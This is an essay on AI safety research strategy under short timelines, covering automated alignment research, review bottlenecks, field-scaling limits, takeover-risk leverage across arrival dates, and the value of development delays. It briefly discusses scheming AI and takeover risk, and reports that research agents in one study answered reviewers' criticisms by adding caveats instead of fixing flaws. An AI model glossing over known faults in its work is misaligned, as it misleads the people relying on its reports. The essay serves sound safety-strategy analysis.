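The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents used less than half of their budgets for AI models, so more money wouldn't have helped them much.

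Two questions make a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems. They planned further tests with newer models, which may do better. The 12 colleagues they surveyed beforehand had also been too pessimistic about part of the work. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve.

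### Who checks the results?

Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the processors for experiments, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At that price, $1 million buys 250,000 hours of agent work, about the number of hours 125 people work in a year. Even if only a small share of the output were worth reading, that share could take up all the time of the senior researchers who have to judge it.

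Software companies have already had this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management wanted to double productivity with AI. The number of *pull requests*, which are packages of proposed changes to the company's code, rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

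The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. People still reviewed more code in total, but if these shares apply to the same growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered much of the difference, looking at 84% of pull requests by the end.

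The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. The result is also less reassuring for alignment, because faulty software often breaks soon after people start using it, whereas a flaw in a safety test may go unnoticed until it matters.

The gains also took time. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months. A safety organisation that adopted these tools a year before the deadline could therefore get the full benefit for only three months, though better tools might shorten the delay. Junior and senior engineers had similar gains, contrary to the impression in the MATS interviews that AI tools favour senior staff.

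AI could take over some of the reviewing as well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, reports that 82% of the criticisms raised only by AI were correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people and 5% for a person paired with an AI. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in different criticisms, while replacing the whole panel with AI loses much of the variety.

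*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference that also supports using both human and AI review. About 54% of the people surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought they overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In the 12-month example, replacing the two months of human review with a few days of AI review would cut the project from 6.6 months to less than five. This may be sensible for a routine experiment, but the human review is probably worth keeping for a result that a company will rely on when it deploys a powerful model.

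### What people would still have to do

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of doing so. He aims for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such AI should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence and could then help to build one. He names three requirements: a way to evaluate the research; AI systems that aren't scheming, or safeguards strong enough to get honest work out of systems that are; and enough time, data, computers and staff.

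Evaluation is hardest for what Carlsmith calls *conceptual* research, which people have to judge by thinking it through because neither experiments nor mathematical proofs can settle its questions. He expects *empirical* alignment research to be much easier to automate, because experts have a good record of judging experiments. He proposes automating empirical work first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

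For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results by working with the system. If a method of checking AI succeeds there, it might also help people judge alignment research that they can't fully follow. But the method may not carry over from physics to questions that nobody can check, and Carlsmith says it remains open how far such methods will go.

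David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, agrees that AI will soon do clearly specified work, such as running an experiment from a written plan. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months. He thinks the remaining limit is the judgement needed to turn a vague worry into a precise question and to decide which questions matter. For example, researchers have to define deceptive behaviour precisely enough to test for it, then check that the test measures what they were worried about. He expected AI to make researchers perhaps twice as productive at this kind of work, but not to replace their judgement within 18 months.

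If Africa is right, cheap AI labour makes senior researchers more valuable, because each good question can now lead to far more experiments. He advises funders to stop paying for people whose main job is to run experiments, and to fund people with good judgement, along with the tools they need. That would make it even harder to train people, since junior researchers have often developed judgement by running experiments.

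The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed fit this view, although the evidence isn't fully independent because Africa graded one of their two papers. Human ideas didn't improve the agents' work in the Anthropic study, but this doesn't contradict Africa's argument, which concerns deciding what to study and how to measure it. People had already chosen the ten failures and how to measure them, so the agents only had to choose a training method. Africa admits that there is very little quantitative evidence on how well AI makes the earlier decisions, and that a breakthrough in checking research could suddenly change his forecast.

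### Leaving unfinished research to AI

If AI will do much of the work later, a project that people can't finish before the deadline may still be worth starting. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes this case for theoretical research that might otherwise take decades. A partly developed theory gives later AI systems something to continue, and lets people direct them to a problem that human experts consider important. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

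Suppose transformative AI is five years away, and AI that can do theoretical research at ten times human speed will be available for the last two of those years. Suppose also that a safety theory needs 22 years of human thinking, done in sequence. If nobody starts until the research AI is available, the AI will take 2.2 years to finish the theory and miss the deadline by more than two months. If people start now, they can do the first three years of thinking and the AI can do the other 19 in 1.9 years, finishing about a month early.

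In this example, however, three years of human work save less than four months of AI work. That saving is decisive only if the project would otherwise narrowly miss the deadline. The stronger reason to start early is that people may contribute something the AI is bad at, such as recognising the right question. If so, a clear statement of the problem and a record of failed approaches may help the AI more than many intermediate results.

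One commenter on the essay thought a short deadline would make such research about a tenth as valuable, because the same people could be working on monitoring or policy instead. They also worried that a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will stay useful. Another commenter pointed out that people can't hand over research to an AI they don't trust.

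The commenters also disagreed about who would decide what the AI works on. One thought that a theory would probably remain unfinished if the leaders of AI companies didn't respect it. Another replied that outsiders can already use nearly the best models for their own research, and that only one company has to keep selling access for this to continue. A further reply was that outsiders might not be able to compete because the companies have far more computing power. A researcher who expects to hand work over to AI could prepare for either outcome by writing down why the problem matters, what a solution would look like and how to check it. One commenter also suggested leaving work that is mostly engineering until AI makes it take little effort.

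### AI development speeds up too

The AI labour that helps safety researchers also helps the people building more capable AI, so transformative AI may arrive sooner. Suppose transformative AI is four years away at today's pace, but after the first year AI doubles the speed of the research behind it. The remaining three years of work then take 1.5 years, and transformative AI arrives after 2.5 years. If AI also makes safety research 1.8 times as fast after the first year, as in the 12-month example, safety researchers complete 1 + 1.5 × 1.8 = 3.7 years' worth of work by then, slightly less than the four years' worth they would have completed without either speed-up.

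With the date fixed at 2.5 years, the same AI labour looks very helpful, because it raises safety work from 2.5 years' worth to 3.7. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second helps a safety team decide whether to use AI once others have set the date. Someone who uses an early forecast also risks counting the acceleration twice, since such forecasts already assume that AI will speed up AI research.

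Safety work that AI can't speed up suffers most when the arrival date moves earlier. A law that takes three years to pass and put into effect would be ready in time if transformative AI were four years away, but not if it were two and a half years away.

AI labour could speed up safety research more or less than it speeds up capabilities research. Carlsmith notes that capabilities research more often has a clear number to improve, which makes it easier to automate. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might progress more slowly because its feedback is harder to obtain. On the other hand, as AI systems take on longer tasks, developers may need longer tests to see whether a new system is better, while some safety questions will still need only short experiments.

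Carlsmith also argues that extra time stays valuable after automation, because rushing through alignment research while AI is improving very quickly would be extremely dangerous. He distinguishes using AI labour for safety as soon as it exists from making that labour available sooner. Using existing models does little to change when advanced AI arrives, but building AI systems that are better at research could bring that date forward. He expects safety-motivated projects to add little to the enormous sums that companies already spend on building such systems.

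## Which limits bite hardest when little time is left?

Hiring that helps a lot over ten years may not help at all within one. The table shows the percentage increase in the work a field would finish by the deadline if it doubled its effort today. Each row assumes only one limit applies, and with no limits the increase would be 100%. The figures come from invented examples, so they illustrate how each limit's effect changes with the time left but don't estimate its size.

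| Limit | What doubles | 1 year left | 3 years left | 10 years left | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duration | Projects | 0% | 33% | 80% | A new project delivers nothing for two years |
| Supervision | Staff, by hiring beginners | −20% | 13% | 54% | Beginners take up senior researchers' time before they produce much |
| Slow spending | Budget | 25% | 75% | 93% | A grant takes nine months to produce its first result |
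| Crowding | Researchers | 41% | 41% | 41% | It depends on how many people work at once, not for how long |
| Depletion | Researchers | 86% | 75% | 62% | The more work the field has done, the harder the remaining problems are |

In the first row, a new project spends two years on building, waiting for a suitable model and testing, then produces as much per year as an established one. Most experiments take less than two years, but reinforcement learning from human feedback took four and a half years to go from its first paper to wide use. If new projects took five years to deliver anything, doubling the number of projects would add nothing to total output with one or three years left, and 50% with ten.

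The supervision row assumes that each senior researcher takes on one beginner, with the same figures as the earlier break-even example, and that half of the beginners become senior after four years. With one year left, the field finishes a fifth less work than if it had hired nobody. The spending row assumes that the money goes to existing organisations, which can hire at current pay. A new organisation that takes 19 months to produce its first result would add nothing in one year and 47% in three.

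The depletion row uses the economists' formula, $dK/dt = a\,L^{\lambda}K^{-\varphi}$, with $\lambda = 1$ (no crowding) and $\varphi = 1$, so doubling the stock of knowledge halves the rate of progress. If the field grew steadily from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, as 80,000 Hours' counts suggest, its past work equals about two and a half years of work by its 2025 staff. Under the formula, knowledge is proportional to the square root of total work, past and future, measured here in years of work by that staff. Over three years, the present staff would add √5.5 − √2.5 = 0.76 units of knowledge, and twice the staff would add √8.5 − √2.5 = 1.33, which is 75% more.

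When the formula includes both crowding and depletion, doubling the researchers adds 37%, 33% and 28% with one, three and ten years left. By that formula alone, hiring works slightly better when time is short, because the field has less time to use up its good problems. A near deadline makes hiring less effective because of factors the formula omits, mainly the time needed to train people and the minimum time projects take.

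The exact percentages would change with the assumptions, but the one-year column is fairly robust. The first entry stays at zero as long as new projects take at least a year, and the second stays negative as long as beginners reduce other people's research by more than they produce in their first year. The order is less certain with ten years left. In this example, crowding then reduces the yield most, followed by supervision, and depletion reduces it more than slow projects do.

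### What would change the order

Capable AI researchers would probably do the most to change which limits matter when little time is left. They don't need years of training, and they can finish some projects in days, as the agents in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures did. If new projects took six months instead of two years, doubling them would add 50% with one year left. But a field that did ten times as much work per year would use up as many problems in one year as the present field would in ten. Depletion would therefore matter much sooner, and with one year left, doubling that field's effort would add 62% instead of 86%.

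AI can't remove every delay, though. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares a superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks practical experience. Some senior jobs depend on having lived through events that happen once a decade, and running more copies of the system can't provide that experience before the events happen. He thinks such a system might need from six months to 20 years to match a senior professional, depending on the profession. This probably matters more for running institutions than for research on current models, where experiments give quick feedback.

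The zero in the first row also depends on unfinished projects being worthless. If a new project is half as useful as an established one during its first two years, doubling the number of projects adds 50% to their total benefit with one year left and 67% with three years left. That assumption is plausible for monitoring, but less so for an unsigned treaty.

Finally, the field could hire experienced people instead of beginners. By the earlier figures for an experienced recruit, doubling the staff this way adds 20% in one year and 60% in three. Supervision would still be a tighter limit than crowding with one year left, but not with three. This is the only one of the three changes that a funder can try immediately, although the field may not find enough experienced people.

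### Fewer useful projects, but more valuable ones

The table compares extra work with what the field would finish anyway, but it doesn't measure how valuable the extra work is. If advanced AI arrives soon, the field will have done less by then, so many of the best problems will still be open and one more person-year could be worth more.

In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, an extra person-year is worth a tenth as much when the total work is ten times as large. If the field stays the same size, by a deadline one year away it will have done as much work as it would in 3.5 years at its present size, compared with 12.5 years for a deadline ten years away. As a rough estimate, an extra year of an experienced researcher's work is therefore worth 3.6 times as much with the nearer deadline.

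But if AI arrives in ten years, the same researcher can work for all ten and contribute 2.8 times as much in total as in the one-year case, even though each year of work adds less. If the field grows by 25% a year, however, the researcher contributes about 10% more in total if AI arrives in one year than if it arrives in ten. With 50% growth, roughly the rate implied by headcounts for 2017 to 2025, they contribute almost four times as much with the one-year arrival. So for someone who can start immediately, the case for focusing on an early arrival depends heavily on how many other people will join later.

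This reasoning doesn't help a beginner, who may produce nothing in the first year. It also depends on a year being long enough for some useful work. If every adequate solution to a problem takes at least three years, extra work on it is worthless when only one year is left, however neglected the problem is.

### Where does effort have the most leverage?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, to assess which ones people should focus on. *Leverage* here means a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario happens. People still have to multiply it by how likely they think the scenario is.

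The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much it reduces the chance of a takeover and on how valuable the future would be without one. The second factor matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if people then ruin the future in some other way. The usual arguments for focusing on early arrival, that the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it, concern only the first factor.

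The note estimates that the future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI arrives around 2035 than around 2027. Reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. In the growth example above, the 10% advantage of early arrival when the field grows by 25% a year would be too small to make up for this difference, but the fourfold advantage at 50% growth would be large enough.

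Each of the note's two authors made this estimate by multiplying four probabilities for each date: the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling almost all resources), avoiding other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later mistakes in how people develop or reconcile their values. Early arrival does worse largely because the authors expect faster progress, which makes it easier for a small group in the US to seize power. Assuming the US is dominant, one of them puts that risk at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. Arrival around 2045 also does worse, mainly because they expect China to be more likely to lead by then, and think extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does.

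These numbers are very rough. One author puts the chance of giving power to people with good enough values at 57% in the 2027 scenario, and the other puts it at 16%. Their estimates of the future's value differ about fivefold for 2027, and they agree only loosely on the ratio between dates, with advantages for 2035 of 29% and 54%. The first author's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 in the note, and using 0.157 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. Forethought calls the note rough and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have put the early scenario ahead.

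So the 30–50% figure isn't enough to decide anyone's career. The distinction between people and money is more useful and better supported. According to the note, talent will probably be the bottleneck if AI arrives soon, because funders would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars with so little time to start projects or train researchers. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start work immediately may therefore be right to focus on early arrival. The note recommends that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035, when organisations would have had time to grow and it might be possible to hire AI researchers on a large scale. This fits both the table and the funding backlog in Chuzeville's scenario.

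For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup, the note tentatively favours arrival dates around 2045. Its reasoning is that this work matters only if there is no AI takeover, and that humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later. It is unclear whether the work itself would be easier by then, since the field would know more but might have less influence over whoever was building AI.

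### Ord's case for projects that take five years

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects. In his Forethought essay, he lists founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, completing a PhD, and rising to a senior position in government. Most of these look worse than quicker options over three years, but some can have far larger effects over ten. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

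He told Wiblin that the chance of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by 20%, or even by 50%. A project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives would still be far better. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for the uncertain arrival date.

A slow project's disadvantage is smaller than 20% or 50%, because AI could also interrupt the alternative. Suppose someone could do either one five-year project or five one-year projects in a row. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, with the same chance each year until it arrives, they have an 80% chance of finishing the long project and would finish 88% of the short ones on average. To be the better choice, the long project needs to be worth only about 10% more than the five short ones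 together. If the five-year chance is 50%, it needs to be worth about a third more.

Those figures leave out neglectedness, which Ord says can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. If work done this year is worth twice as much as work done in five years, because the field will be larger by then, slow projects have to achieve much more to be worth choosing. His examples are also successes, and a fair comparison would include the many people who spent five years on an organisation or a book that changed little.

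In the top comment on the forum version of Ord's Forethought essay, a reader agrees that the arrival date is very uncertain but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. They put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about 50%. They argue that near-term plans are easier to make because less will have changed, and that work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less true.

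That asymmetry seems right for much technical work. A monitor built for 2027 can be improved in 2030, but a fellowship that starts producing senior researchers in 2031 won't help if advanced AI arrives in 2027. The asymmetry is weaker for work that needs an early start. Forethought accepts that work aimed at an early date builds a research community for later, but warns that putting off all long-term work would still sacrifice something.

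Ord agrees that work on early arrival has special advantages, and thinks governments still do too little of it. He suggests that people specialise, so that someone prepares for each plausible date without everyone having to prepare for all of them. This partly resolves the disagreement, because the commenter's advice is about what *most* people should do. Both could be right if a minority with unusually good long-term opportunities pursued them.

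### What is an extra year worth?

So far we have kept the date fixed. To compare time with money, we can delay the date by one year and ask how many extra staff would be needed to achieve as much by the original date. With a crowding exponent of 0.5, it takes four times the staff to match twice the time, whatever the level of depletion.

The table applies this to a field that spends $1 billion a year. In the last column, employers have to raise pay to attract more people, and a 1% rise brings in only 0.5% more staff.

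| Years left | Staff needed to match an extra year | Extra cost at current pay | Extra cost if pay has to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | $3 billion | $63 billion |
| 3 | 1.8 times as many | $2.3 billion | $14 billion |
| 10 | 1.2 times as many | $2.1 billion | $8 billion |

Paying the present staff for the extra year would cost $1 billion, so even at current pay, extra people cost at least twice as much as extra time. If pay has to rise, the difference is very large when the deadline is near. The last column probably overstates the cost over ten years, since higher pay would attract more people to train. With one year left, it may understate the cost, because a field of 1,000 could not find 3,000 suitable people within weeks at any salary.

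An extra year late in the process may also be worth more than an early one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models show these failures, he thinks "an extra year or two" before they become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time to work on alignment.

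According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wants to use the time for more reliable operations, alignment, research on how models work internally, and testing. Much of this work is on existing models and can be divided among people, so an extra year or two could make a real difference. That much time would do little for a theory that takes as long to develop as the longest pieces in Soares's toy model.

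Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a year or two isn't enough, and that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. His reason is that researchers aren't close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a similarly long slowdown, through an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Amodei says only that one more year would greatly reduce the risk, so he and Lifland could agree about the value of that year and still disagree about whether it's enough.

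### How much time would current proposals buy?

A rule that delays one step usually delays advanced AI by less than the length of that delay, because companies can work on other steps in the meantime. At the end of November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

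Anthropic's own measures are smaller. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model in this way, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay.

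Yet Anthropic says the six-week delay helped it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix over 18,000 security issues. If that is typical, the main benefit of a short delay comes from what people do differently during it, not from a later arrival of advanced AI. The company might have gained some of this benefit by moving the staff without a delay. The count is also weak evidence about risk, because it doesn't show how many of the issues were serious.

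### Why delay isn't pure gain

The comparison with staffing leaves out the harm done by waiting. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he's right, many people would die because of an extra year's delay. Those deaths should be counted, even if someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction might accept them.

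A delay could also change which country leads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland sees the same concern as a reason to seek an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than the delay he thinks is necessary. So a delay that both countries accept could be worth much more than an equally long delay in only one.

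A later arrival also means more years in which AI makes weapons or war more dangerous but can't yet help much to prevent them. Forethought raises this concern, but the added risk seems small by its own estimates. Its two estimates of the chance of avoiding such catastrophes are 1 and 1.5 percentage points lower in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, or less than 0.2 points for each year of delay. If an extra year reduced the risk of takeover by one point, that would far outweigh the added risk. The estimates are guesses, however, and a delay that increased tension between the US and China could add far more risk.

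The benefit of a delay also depends on how it ends. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but he told Wiblin that it could backfire by provoking a backlash, letting companies accumulate computing power, or leaving many of them just below the limit and ready to race once it was lifted. For example, if a two-year moratorium let companies compress the next three years of progress into one, safety researchers would gain two years with current models but lose two with the more advanced ones they most need to study. Ord thinks a long moratorium might instead come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to maintain, and governments could limit the accumulation of computing power by restricting chipmaking equipment.

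### What a researcher, a newcomer and a funder could do

Experienced researchers can usually do the most good by starting with work they can finish in about a year. Their time is more valuable than anyone else's if AI arrives early, and much of what they produce will still be useful if it doesn't. The main exception is someone with a rare opportunity, such as a credible chance to found a new field or take a senior government post. Experienced researchers who expect an early arrival should also prioritize supervising trainees who are nearly independent, since a beginner may not contribute enough before the deadline to justify the time spent supervising them.

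A newcomer who starts training as a researcher can do very little if advanced AI arrives in a year. So it makes sense for them to plan for later dates, when their choice matters more, even if they think an early arrival is quite likely. But the longest training isn't necessarily best. If AI arrives within nine years, a job in which they do half as much as a senior researcher from the second year onwards produces more in total than a PhD that makes them fully productive after five years. The PhD produces more only if AI arrives later than that. Newcomers who already have experience in security, engineering or government may be able to help much sooner than either route suggests.

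For funders, the main question is how soon each grant can produce something. If advanced AI may arrive within a year or two, the best options are extra work at existing organisations, quick renewals, and computers for teams that are short of them. New organisations and training programmes make sense if it arrives later. Funders who follow Forethought's advice to focus on arrival dates around 2035 still have reason to spend before the 2030s, because organisations and supervisors take years to develop.

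A funder can also pay for work that might delay the date, such as research on how to verify an international agreement. Suppose a $100 million programme has a 2% chance of delaying the date by a year when three years are left. Based on the table, and after subtracting the $1 billion it would cost to staff the extra year, that chance is worth about $27 million if the field can hire good people at current pay, and about $260 million if it has to bid up salaries. The harder it is to turn money into research before the deadline, the stronger the case for spending some of it on delaying the deadline, provided the delay wouldn't do more harm than good.
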